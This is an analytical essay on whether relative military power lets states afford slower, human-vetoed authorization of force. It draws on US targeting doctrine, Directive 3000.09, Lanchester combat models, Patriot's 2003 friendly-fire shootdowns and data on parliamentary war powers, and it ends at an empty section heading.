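# Relative power and slower force authorization: which states can afford human vetoes over military force

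## What is slower force authorization, and what does it mean to afford it?

Force authorization is the decision, by a person or body entitled to make it, that a military may use force. In most armed forces, a request to drop a bomb usually goes through an approval chain, the sequence of people who must agree first. Each of them takes time, during which the target can drive away or the enemy can shoot.

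One view is that only strong states can accept the military disadvantages of slower authorization. A military that far outclasses its enemy can let some targets escape, take time to consider a lawyer's objection and still win. A military that is losing, or fighting an equal, has no such margin and will remove people from the authorization process. If that is right, human vetoes over force should be found mainly among the dominant powers.

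This has some surface support. Schogol, a Pentagon reporter for the news site Task & Purpose, quotes the retired US general Ross Coffman, who says the United States is not using AI to replace humans, while China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are trying to do so with weapons that fire automatically when a sensor detects movement. But this is one American officer's account of his country's rivals, and all four are both weaker than the United States and autocracies, so we can't tell from his comparison whether strength or political system explains the difference.

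### Which decision carries the veto

A veto can apply to the decision to go to war, the approval of a single strike, or the release of nuclear weapons, and the time available for each differs widely. A government that starts a war, or joins someone else's, generally chooses when to act, so a week of parliamentary debate may do it little harm. A week's delay does far more harm when the enemy has already crossed the border. A strike can wait days if the target is a bridge, minutes if it is a truck, and hardly at all if it is an incoming missile. The hard case for nuclear release is an enemy launch already under way. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a leader who wants to fire back before it lands has only part of that time.

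A state can therefore allow many vetoes over one decision and few over another. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and several officers may have to agree on an air strike, yet the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Whether the United States can afford human vetoes depends on the decision.

### One strike request

Suppose a drone's camera picks up what looks like a mobile missile launcher on a road. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026) describes US doctrine as routing the use of force through formal targeting, with prioritized targets and approved engagements under a hierarchical command. For the launcher, that means roughly the following.

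An analyst has to decide what the object is. Software can mark it as a probable launcher, but an analyst who thinks it is a fuel truck can stop the process there. If the identification holds, staff nominate the launcher as a target and check it against the commander's objectives, the rules of engagement and the lists of protected sites. An intelligence officer or a lawyer can object at this point. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes the Pentagon's 230-page manual for this work, which includes a warning in bold type about "negative strategic repercussions" from careless target selection. Planners then choose a weapon and a unit to deliver it, and estimate how many civilians the blast might kill. A high estimate can push the request up to a more senior officer. A commander with authority over that kind of engagement then approves or refuses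 the strike, with advice from a lawyer. The crew can still hold fire, for example because a bus has pulled up next to the launcher.

Somebody can therefore say no at four points, and software now shortens most of the process before the commander's decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, describe how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps adopted the Maven Smart System, which merges sensor feeds, intelligence reports and unit positions into one picture for the people choosing targets. In 2022, 20 people in the corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An unnamed official quoted in Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* describes a process in which operators give a generative AI system a list of possible targets, the system ranks them, and people review the ranking.

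The figure of 20 against 2,000 counts staff, not approvers, so it doesn't show that anyone lost the right to refuse. But many refusals in a chain like this one come informally, from someone who happens to be looking at the target and thinks something is wrong, and 20 people doing the work of 2,000 have much less time for that. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) makes a similar point about shorter decision cycles, and adds that AI output looks authoritative, which encourages people to defer to it. US law does little to prevent this. It makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they can use AI, according to CNN reporting carried by KTVZ.

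How much an extra approver matters depends on how slow the rest of the process is. Planned air strikes run on what the US military calls the joint air tasking cycle, which takes 72 hours to match targets, weapons, aircraft and crews. Its latency, the time one decision takes from request to answer, is about three days. Its throughput, the number of decisions the system completes in a given time, is much better than that latency suggests, because the cycles overlap and sorties still fly every day. An approver who adds an hour to a three-day wait makes almost no difference, but an hour's delay in striking a launcher on the road probably lets it escape. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI tools could shorten the 72 hours a great deal. If the tools cut it to six, an hour of human review would go from about one percent of the total wait to about a seventh, though the reviewer would be no slower.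 Automating the rest of the chain makes each remaining human look like a bigger source of delay, in weak and strong militaries alike.

### In the loop, on the loop, and Directive 3000.09

Discussions of military AI usually classify human control by where the person stands relative to a "loop" of detecting, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, the machine selects and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person is slow, distracted or cut off, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire and the military loses the target, while a weapon with a human on the loop fires anyway and may kill someone by mistake.

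The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), generally called Directive 3000.09. It doesn't use the phrases "in the loop" or "on the loop", but Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, matches them to the directive's categories. In-the-loop control roughly corresponds to a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. On-the-loop control is closest to an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, which picks its own targets but lets an operator break off the attack. The directive also allows for autonomous weapons that nobody supervises once an operator has switched them on.

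The Pentagon requires all of these to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The glossary defines "operating state" and "state transition matrix" but not that phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision kept the ambiguity of the 2012 version. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the wording had become a centerpiece of the American position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been significant. Allied wording is hardly more exact. The Cove, an Australian Army site, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO.

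The vagueness allows commanders to exercise judgment early. A commander who sends an armed drone over a particular valley for two hours, with instructions to hit radar trucks, has arguably exercised judgment over every truck it hits. This is pre-delegation, permission that a commander gives in advance for subordinates or machines to use force under stated conditions. The directive allows it, but requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or request more input.

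The firmer requirements apply to buying weapons rather than firing them. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a panel of the same rank must approve them again before troops receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against rapid or overwhelming attacks by objects such as missiles and drones. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent need. The directive does not bind the CIA, as Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out. It also covers only weapons, which leaves out much of the software now speeding up the strike chain. A House draft described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* would cover software for planning and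 target selection.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official telling reporters that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop." That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further human intervention once activated. The official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon, which is a much weaker assurance.

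The policy is also changing. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), a January 2026 Pentagon memo appears to drop the human-judgment requirement. A presidential memorandum of June 5, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version weakened commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026). Meanwhile, senators have drafted their own rules.

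### One leader's monopoly and a distributed veto

Nobody in the launcher story could stop a determined president. The analyst, the lawyer, the commander and the crew can each hold up a strike, and the officials who review new weapons can block a design, but they all work under the same secretary and commander in chief, who can overrule or replace them. The government presents this chain of command as a virtue. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes it as running from the American people through their elected president to the warfighter.

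A distributed veto is an arrangement in which several people, not all answering to one leader, can each stop a use of force. Suppose two countries both take six hours to approve a strike. In one, every request waits for a president who insists on deciding personally. In the other, a request needs the agreement of the president, a delegate of the legislature and a judge. An enemy would face the same delay from both, but the first process gives the president more control over the army and the second gives him less. A refusal is only advice if the leader can fire the person who refuses and get a yes from the replacement before the target is gone.

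The military disadvantages differ too. Under a monopoly, one person has to review every request, so requests queue when many arrive at once or the leader is asleep. A distributed veto can avoid the queue if members consider requests at the same time, in which case the wait is as long as the slowest member takes. But it also leads to more refusals, because any member can block a request. If five people each independently turn down one request in twenty, only about 77 percent of requests survive all five. In practice the loss would be smaller, because members look at the same evidence and would often refuse the same strikes. A state that wants a distributed veto has to plan for strikes that never happen as well as strikes that happen late.

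### Slack is different from power

Military slack is the amount of performance a military can give up and still achieve its aim with losses it accepts. A state can afford a veto when the veto reduces performance by less than the state's slack. Slack depends on the state's aim, its enemy, and the losses it considers acceptable, none of which a count of tanks measures.

France and Ukraine show that a more powerful state can be less able to tolerate slower force authorization. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), Ukraine spent an estimated $84.1 billion on its military in 2025 and France $68 billion. By that measure, Ukraine is the more powerful state. But Ukraine's spending is 40 percent of its economy and pays for a war of survival, while France's is 2 percent and no one is invading it. France could take an extra day to deliberate on most military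 questions with little harm.

Slack also varies within a single military. The United States has the richest armed forces in the world, with a trillion-dollar budget, but Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised defensive systems from senior review because a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has no time to spare. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that American Patriot and Aegis air defenses could already engage incoming missiles automatically in the 1980s, once operators enabled it.

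Most slack comes from relative power, a state's capability compared with that of the opponent it faces, so the choice of measure matters. Military spending, the usual measure, shows what a state spends now but not what it could spend. Total output overstates what a huge, poor country could spend, because its people consume nearly everything they produce. In 2018 the political scientist Michael Beckley argued for a net measure, which counts what a country has left after the costs of production, of feeding and housing its people, and of policing and protecting them. As a rough proxy he multiplied GDP by GDP per head, reasoning that richer countries lose a smaller share of their output to those costs.

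The table applies his shortcut to 2025. GDP is calculated from SIPRI's figures for military spending and its share of GDP, and the populations used are about 340 million for the United States, 1.4 billion for China, 145 million for Russia and 52 million for South Korea.

| Country | Military spending, 2025 ($ billion) | Spending (US = 100) | GDP × GDP per head (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | 100 | 100 |
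| China | 336 (estimate) | 35 | 10 |
| Russia | 190 (estimate) | 20 | 1.6 |
| South Korea | 47.8 | 5 | 2.3 |

Russia spends four times as much as South Korea, but South Korea ranks higher on the net measure. China spends a third as much as the United States and has a tenth of the American level on the net measure. I would not rely heavily on the exact numbers.

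## How much delay can a stronger force absorb, and when does strength buy no time?

Spending figures rank militaries, but they don't show how much more slowly one of them could shoot before it started to lose. Estimating that takes a model of a battle, and the standard simple one comes from the English engineer Frederick Lanchester. His *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916) contrasts ancient battles with modern ones. A swordsman fights roughly one man at a time, so a general who sends a thousand men against five hundred still gets about five hundred duels. Riflemen can all shoot at the same few enemies, so the smaller force takes more fire per man than it can return. Lanchester's equations for these situations are now called the linear law, for one-on-one fighting, and the square law, for aimed fire.

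### The square law

Let $A$ and $B$ be the numbers of units (soldiers, tanks or aircraft) that two sides have at some moment $t$. Let $a$ be the number of B's units that one unit of A destroys per hour, and $b$ the number of A's units that one unit of B destroys per hour. With aimed fire,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

Here $dA/dt$ is the rate at which A's numbers change, and the minus sign means they fall. A's loss rate depends only on how many enemies are shooting at it and how effective each one is.

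Now multiply the equation for A by $aA$ and the equation for B by $bB$. Both right-hand sides become $-abAB$, so the left-hand sides are equal:

$$aA\frac{dA}{dt} = bB\frac{dB}{dt}$$

This means that $aA^2$ and $bB^2$ always fall by the same amount, and the gap between them never changes. Whichever side starts with the larger of these two quantities still has units left when the other runs out. If A starts with $A_0$ units, B starts with $B_0$, and A wins, the number of A's units that survive is

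$$A_{\text{end}} = \sqrt{A_0^2 - \frac{b}{a}B_0^2}$$

A slower approval chain lowers $a$ and leaves $b$ alone. Side A still wins as long as $a/b$ stays above $(B_0/A_0)^2$.

If 200 units fight 100 of equal quality, the larger side ends with $\sqrt{40{,}000 - 10{,}000}$, or about 173, and so loses about 27. If approvals halve its rate of fire, it loses about 59. At a third of the rate it loses 100, as many as its enemy. At a quarter, the two sides destroy each other, and below that the larger side loses the battle. Losses rise this steeply partly because the fight lasts longer. At half the rate of fire, the larger side needs about 2.3 times as long to win, and the enemy keeps shooting throughout.

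The table gives the larger side's losses for three different leads.

| Starting numbers | Full rate of fire | 90% | Half | A third | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 against 100 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 200 against 100 | 27 | 30 | 59 | 100 | all 200 |
| 110 against 100 | 64 | 79 | defeat | defeat | defeat |

A force with a ten-to-one lead loses five more units if it fires at half its normal rate, and a force with a two-to-one lead loses 32 more. A side with 110 units against 100 is fighting a near-peer, a rival strong enough to put the outcome in doubt, and it loses if its rate of fire drops by more than about 17 percent. For the two larger forces, delay adds casualties long before it causes defeat. A government that would abandon a war after 50 deaths may therefore be able to tolerate less delay than its lead suggests.

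Refusals lower the rate of fire too. If they cut all of a side's fire to 77 percent, as in the earlier example of five approvers, the force of 200 would lose about 35 units instead of 27, and the force of 110 would lose the battle.

Suppose a crew takes ten minutes to find, aim at and hit a target, then sits idle while it waits for permission to attack the next one. A force of 200 fighting 100 could wait 30 minutes each time before the battle became a draw, while a force of 110 could wait about two. These figures overstate the effect on a whole army, because infantry in a firefight shoot under standing rules without asking permission. Formal approval mostly slows air strikes, long-range artillery and armed drones, so $a$ falls for only part of the force.

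Numbers can make up for so much slowness because they are squared in Lanchester's law. In his example, a machine gun does as much damage as sixteen riflemen, yet replacing a battalion of 1,000 riflemen takes 250 gunners, because each gunner attracts the fire that four riflemen would have shared and lasts a quarter as long. A sixteenfold advantage in firepower per person is worth only a fourfold advantage in numbers. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) gives the same result for the weaker side, which needs about four times the effectiveness to hold an army twice its size to a draw.

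But only units in the fight count. In another of Lanchester's examples, 1,400 men meet 1,000 and win with a loss of about 400. If the 1,000 can instead fight them as two separate halves of 700, they destroy the first half with a loss of about 300 and then meet the second on equal terms. How much delay a state can absorb therefore depends on its local margin, meaning its lead in a particular place and period. A state with the largest military in the world may have a small local margin, or none, where the fighting starts.

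### The linear law

Artillery often fires into an area without aiming at individual people, and such fire hits more when the area has more people in it. In *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), the linear law covers this kind of indirect fire as well as ancient combat with hand weapons. Losses now depend on the numbers on both sides:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bAB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aAB$$

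with $a$ and $b$ as rates for each pair of opposing units. Multiplying the equation for A by $a$ and the one for B by $b$ again makes the right-hand sides equal. This time the quantity that stays constant is $aA - bB$, a result that *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) states as a theorem. A wins as long as $a/b$ stays above $B_0/A_0$, with no square.

The stronger side has much less slack under this law than under the square law. A force of 200 fighting 100 can lose half its rate of fire before the battle becomes a draw, compared with three quarters under the square law. A force of 110 fighting 100 can lose only about 9 percent. Greater numbers also no longer reduce the larger side's losses. Even at its full rate of fire, the force of 200 loses 100 units, compared with 27 under the square law.

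### How well the laws fit real battles

The best evidence for the square law comes from Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces took from Japan in 36 days in 1945. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) fitted the law's equations to the daily number of American troops in action. With the best-fitting rates, the law accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation. Those rates imply that each Japanese defender put Americans out of action about five times as fast as each American put Japanese defenders out of action.

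The battle is a useful test of slack because the Americans had a large lead, landing 73,000 troops against 21,500, and still suffered heavy losses. If all 73,000 had come ashore on the first day (19,000 came later in the first week), Stymfal's fitted rates would give American losses of about 18,000. If the American rate of fire were also halved, they would still take the island, but with losses of about 48,000.

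That arithmetic depends on the model's fit, which is weaker than it looks. Stymfal compared the model only with American numbers, so the daily Japanese strength is an estimate from the model's own equations. The linear law also accounted for 90 percent of the variation, and a wide range of formulas between the linear and square laws accounted for more than 99 percent. The square law treats the American loss rate as constant, but when he calculated it day by day, it fluctuated and drifted downward over the battle.

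Lanchester's equations fit bigger land battles much worse. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, tested them on daily data from the 1943 tank battle of Kursk and the 1944 German offensive in the Ardennes. None of the basic laws fit well or consistently beat the others. A review of these tests by Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), *Putting the art before the force*, reports that Lucas and another colleague raised the share of variation explained to about 80 percent by splitting Kursk into four phases. But using the average losses in each phase did just as well, so the equations added nothing.

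Pincombe and colleagues found that the German army's daily use of small-arms ammunition at Kursk had no relation to the number of German soldiers in the battle. Soviet losses did follow the amount of ammunition the Germans fired. Lanchester's equations assume instead that twice as many soldiers fire twice as many bullets. If the number of soldiers doesn't determine the volume of fire, having more of them doesn't automatically make up for slower approvals.

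Christopher Lawrence runs The Dupuy Institute, which built several of these data sets. In the institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), he reviewed nine such studies and concluded that none had established either law for ground combat. His list leaves out Iwo Jima. He also writes that Lanchester didn't think the square law applied on land, which is hard to reconcile with the rifle battalions and armies of 50,000 in Lanchester's own examples.

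The 17 percent figure is therefore not a sound basis for war planning. Still, a side that destroys its enemies more slowly usually leaves them longer to shoot back, and a side with a big lead can better bear the extra losses.

### Staff can make up for a long queue

The rate $a$ in Lanchester's equations measures throughput, so an hour-long approval doesn't lower it as long as another approved target is always waiting. An artillery battery with a long list of approved bunkers fires as fast as its crew can load, even if each bunker spent an hour in review. The crew in the earlier example lost so much because it stood idle between requests.

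Keeping the list full is mostly a staffing problem. Suppose a military wants to strike a thousand targets a day, about the pace at which the United States opened its 2026 campaign against Iran, and wants three people to spend 20 minutes each on every target. That is 60,000 minutes of reviewing per day, which requires about 42 reviewers at work at any moment, or 125 people on eight-hour shifts. The real number would be higher because requests come in bursts. If half of the day's targets arrived within four hours, all 125 would have to work at once just to keep up.

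Three reviewers take an hour per target if they work one after another, but 20 minutes if they work at the same time. Reviewing in sequence saves a little labor, because a refusal spares the later reviewers, but most militaries in a hurry would prefer the extra work to the longer wait.

Hiring 125 reviewers would add back only about six percent of the staff that the XVIII Airborne Corps saved on targeting. A poorer state could probably find that many too. Lawyers and intelligence officers with the right training are scarce, but any army that strikes a thousand targets a day already has a large staff. The need to strike many targets is therefore a poor excuse for dropping reviews, in weak militaries as well as strong ones.

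Hiring more reviewers doesn't shorten the 20 minutes one person needs to review one video, though. If the target will be gone in ten minutes, or will hit the reviewer's own ship in one, there isn't time for the review.

### Missiles, drones and other deadlines

In the winter of 2023–24 the US Navy had about 7,000 sailors in the Red Sea, defending shipping against a far weaker opponent, the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, the poorest country in the Middle East. According to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*, crews often have only seconds to decide whether to engage an incoming drone or missile and with which weapon. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told CBS, in remarks quoted by The Palestine Chronicle, that a Houthi missile is in the air for about 75 seconds, of which the captain has 9 to 15. In Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented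 deployment*, the destroyer's captain gave a similar figure of 9 to 20 seconds from start to finish. His ship had 51 engagements in six months, and he credited pre-planned responses, which the crew had practiced before any missile was in the air.

America's other ships and aircraft did not lengthen those seconds. Lanchester's equations don't help either, because they treat fire as a steady stream and missiles arrive in a burst. In 1995, Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a different model, in which the number of missiles that hit is the number that arrive minus the number that the defenders stop. If five missiles arrive and a ship has time to stop four, one hits. If an extra approval leaves time to stop only three, two hit. Because a single hit can disable a warship, the harm from delay comes all at once.

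A drone swarm requires many decisions to fire in a short time. If 30 drones reach a base within a minute, and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, one officer can clear six of them. Five officers can clear all 30, provided that software gives each officer different drones. Requiring three people to agree on every shot raises the number to fifteen, which a large base could still manage. But more officers don't help against a missile that appears on radar eight seconds before impact, because approving a shot takes ten. Failures in base defense quickly lead to deaths, as when a drone strike killed three American service members in Jordan in January 2024.

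A stronger, richer military can gain some time by using radar aircraft, satellites and outlying ships to detect an attack earlier. A drone flying at 180 kilometers per hour takes 20 minutes to cover 60 kilometers and 100 seconds to cover five. Three people might have time to discuss the drone if the base detects it at 60 kilometers, but not at five. Warning time can't exceed the weapon's total flight time. If a missile flies for 75 seconds, even perfect warning gives only 75 seconds, minus the time the interceptor needs. Leaders considering a nuclear launch on warning face the same limit, with far more at stake.

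Strength helps more against fleeting targets. A mobile launcher on the road may leave before three successive reviews are finished. A military with many drones will probably see it again, but one with few may not. If a slow approval chain loses half of all such targets at each sighting, a force that sees every launcher four times still hits about 94 percent of them, while a force that sees each one once hits 50 percent. A launcher that gets away can still fire before it is seen again. A dominant military can often accept that risk, since its air defenses may stop the missile and its survival isn't in question, but a state whose power stations are the launcher's targets may not be able to.

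### Seizing land before anyone can vote

A fait accompli is a quick seizure that the attacker completes before the other side can respond. The usual worry in Europe is that Russia would take a strip of Estonia or Latvia in a few days and then dare NATO to take it back. NATO is much stronger than Russia overall, but most of its troops are far from the border, so it may be the weaker side there during those days. If its governments spend that time deciding whether to fight, most of their forces will arrive after Russia has taken the territory.

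The governments can deliberate for longer once the seizure is over, but retaking ground takes more force than holding it. The fitted rates from Iwo Jima give a rough idea of how much more. Under the square law, 300 units that counterattack 100 equally effective units in the open lose about 17. If each defender is five times as effective, as the Japanese were on Iwo Jima, the attackers lose 100. With only 200 units they lose the battle, because they need more than 2.2 times the defenders' numbers to overcome a fivefold advantage. Iwo Jima was an extreme case because the Japanese had months to fortify it. Troops who arrived last week are much less secure, but every week of debate lets them dig in deeper.

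Troops on the border can fire on an invading column without a parliamentary vote if their governments have authorized it in advance. This is a fairly simple answer to the best argument that even a dominant alliance can't wait for slow authorization. The larger war does wait for a vote, including sending reinforcements, striking targets inside the attacker's territory, and launching the counteroffensive. Some of that can be delayed several days, and some, such as moving troops forward, can begin before anybody has decided to use them. An alliance with enough soldiers near the border has time for the debate, while one that relies on reinforcements from another continent has to decide faster. In this case, a strong state makes time for a veto by stationing troops abroad in peacetime.

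### What Patriot cost in 2003

Strength has not bought the United States time in missile defense, where it has had weapons that can fire without human control for decades. The Phalanx, a gun that protects ships at close range, can fire autonomously when planes or missiles attack, with operators present to take over, according to Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*. Aegis, on American cruisers and destroyers, and the Army's Patriot missile batteries also have automatic modes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

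*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two modes. Semi-automatic mode keeps an operator in the loop. In automatic mode the operator is only on the loop, and the battery fires unless someone stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the United States built to stop nuclear missiles in conditions where almost anything in the sky would have been hostile. The Army first advised crews to leave automatic mode off. In 1991, however, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, because engaging ballistic missiles is too fast and complicated to do by hand. Its apparent success led the Army to trust it.

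During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that these were two of 11 Patriot engagements by American units in the war, and describes a culture that rewarded crews for reacting quickly and trusting the system without question.

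Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, judged eight of the other nine engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and no Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths. The panel also found faults unrelated to automation. The electronic system that tells friend from foe worked very poorly, and batteries had such weak links to other radars that each could be "very much alone." The panel still called for more operator control, because crews were running a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired nine missiles at the areas they defended while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

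The ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles affects which states can accept human vetoes. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is only about one in 20,000, but there were so few real missiles that 18 percent of American engagements hit friendly aircraft. Had Iraq fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 percent. A military that controls the sky fills it with its own aircraft, so most of what an automatic battery could shoot by mistake is friendly. A state under a barrage, with its air force on the ground, risks much less by automating. Dominant militaries therefore benefit more from a human check on air defense and can also accept one more easily.

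The Army and Air Force added checks during the war, and both attempts went badly in different ways. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered launchers onto standby, so that a battery could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody set a launcher back to ready. Hawley calls this a "second look." Radar interference then created a false missile track, and a tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode and would fire once their launchers were ready. The interceptor flew out, found no missile, and picked up the F/A-18.

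The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defense, without its specific approval. Ballistic missile timelines are often too short to request approval, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. No battery fired again in that phase of the war, and Iraq happened to launch nothing else for them to shoot at. The coalition was winning so easily that it could switch off a major defense to protect its own pilots. A state whose cities were hit by missiles every night would have found that very hard.

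Putting a person back in charge of each shot doesn't solve the problem when seconds matter. In December 2024, people aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg decided to fire at two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea within about a minute, destroying one and missing the other, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The pilots of the destroyed jet ejected, and nobody suffered a major injury. The captain was confused and there were only seconds to act, and the crew's informal veto failed too. The Navy's summary, which SeaWaves reposted, blamed poor joint training, weak cohesion in the strike group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the ship, meaning that crew members who might have objected didn't do so strongly enough.

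### Approving the switch instead of the shot

If nobody has time to approve a shot, several people can still approve in advance the conditions under which a machine may fire. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes this for military robots in general, with people commanding the mission beforehand instead of controlling each action. On a ship, the captain, the commander of the strike group and whoever manages the airspace would all have to agree before the crew enables automatic fire. They can spend an hour deciding if intelligence suggests that an attack is a day away.

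Much of the usual approval chain can move to that point without slowing the interception. The approvers can limit the weapon to objects above a certain speed, from a certain direction, during the next four hours. They can cap the number of shots and keep friendly aircraft in corridors where the weapon won't fire, which the Defense Science Board recommended after Iraq. A lawyer can check the civilian air routes in advance.

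Nobody can make a judgment early if it depends on facts that aren't known yet. The three officers can agree in advance that supersonic objects diving at the ship are hostile, since very little else behaves that way. They can't agree in the morning that a slow aircraft on a strange heading at noon will be hostile, because it might be an airliner with a broken transponder. Attacks on land have the same problem, since a radar truck may have a bus next to it by the time a drone arrives. Early approval works best where the target is easy to recognize and bystanders are rare, and a missile over open water fits those conditions much better than a man with a rifle in a town.

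The Patriot launchers on standby were an early approval of this kind, and the F/A-18 was shot down because the man at the switch didn't realize he was approving a shot. So whoever turns the system on has to understand that doing so is the decision to use force, and the approval has to expire. Three signatures are a real check if they cover four hours, but they amount to pre-delegation if they cover the whole war. Renewing the approval every four hours takes more staff, which most militaries can provide.

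Several people can also each hold a switch that turns the system off. This distributed veto adds no latency because the weapon doesn't wait for them, but it depends on their attention. Hawley, drawing on long experience, says people are very poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it isn't. He complains that the military's requirement for "positive human control" often means little more than a warm body at the console. An off switch is more useful for stopping the second mistake than the first, because once one friendly aircraft has been shot down, anyone holding the switch has a good reason to use it. In 2003, more than a week passed between the shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18.

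## Do less threatened democracies give parliaments a veto over war?

A government considering joining a war abroad usually has time to ask parliament first, and in some democracies parliament can refuse. That power is closer to a distributed veto than anything inside a military, because a head of government can't simply replace a legislator who votes no.

*Parliaments in security policy* (Mello and Peters, 2018) describes an older view that parliamentary procedure is too cumbersome for a field that needs swift decisions. A country with dangerous neighbors has the most to lose from delay, so it should be the least willing to give parliament a veto, as the historian Otto Hintze argued of land powers in 1906. If so, vetoes should be common in safe countries, which are not necessarily the strong ones.

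### Forty-nine democracies, 1989 to 2004

Peters and Wagner (2010), in *External Threat and Democratic Institutions*, tested whether less threatened democracies are more likely to give parliaments a veto over war. Their data covered 616 country-years (one country in one year). They included a country only in years when it scored 9 or 10 on Polity, a standard index of democracy, and left out Taiwan and three democracies without armed forces.

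A country counted as having a veto in a given year if its government needed parliament's approval before sending troops on a mission. A companion paper, *Parliamentary War Powers Around the World, 1989–2004. A New Dataset* (Wagner, Peters and Glahn 2010), explains why only prior approval counts. A parliament that votes after troops are deployed may back a mission it would have refused at the start, because bringing troops home has greater drawbacks than never sending them. Small exceptions didn't disqualify a country, so Ireland counts as having a veto even though its government can send up to 12 soldiers without approval. A country did not count if parliament voted only on formal declarations of war, which governments now hardly ever issue, or if NATO missions were exempt.

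Parliament had a veto in 209 country-years and lacked one in 356. The analysis excludes another 51 that were unclear, including every year for Italy, where the parties never agreed on what the law required. Governments mostly obeyed the veto rules. Wagner and colleagues found one obvious violation, in 2004, when Chile's president sent more than 300 troops to Haiti without asking the Senate.

Peters and Wagner measured threat by military spending as a share of GDP and by involvement in militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Spending, averaged over three years, ranged from 0.4 percent of GDP in Trinidad and Tobago to 14.5 percent in Israel. Each dispute under way added one point to a country's dispute score, and a finished dispute counted for less with every year that passed. The dispute data stop in 2001.

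They also controlled for past military failure, whether the system was parliamentary or presidential, and British constitutional tradition, measured by Commonwealth membership. They had to leave a fourth control, recent transition to democracy, out of the regressions because it covered too few countries.

| Year | Average spending, veto / no veto (% of GDP) | Odds ratio, spending | Average dispute score, veto / no veto | Odds ratio, disputes |
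|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 2.0 / 3.7 | 0.30 | 2.5 / 4.3 | 0.80 (not significant) |
| 1994 | 1.9 / 3.2 | 0.16 | 1.1 / 4.2 | 0.31 |
| 1999 | 1.6 / 2.7 | 0.13 | 1.9 / 4.6 | 0.23 |
| 2004 | 1.4 / 2.1 | 0.27 (10% level only) | no data | no data |

An odds ratio shows how the odds of having a veto change when the threat measure rises by one unit and the other factors stay the same. If a country that would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of having a veto spent one more percentage point of GDP on its military, that chance would fall to 23 percent on the 1989 figures and about 12 percent on the 1999 figures. One more dispute under way would instead lower it from 50 percent to 44 percent on the 1989 figures and 19 percent on the 1999 figures.

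More threatened democracies were less likely to have a veto, on both measures and in every year of the table. Threat had no such relation to how democratic a country was overall. Countries that scored 9 on Polity faced about as much threat as countries that scored 10.

### How much the numbers can support

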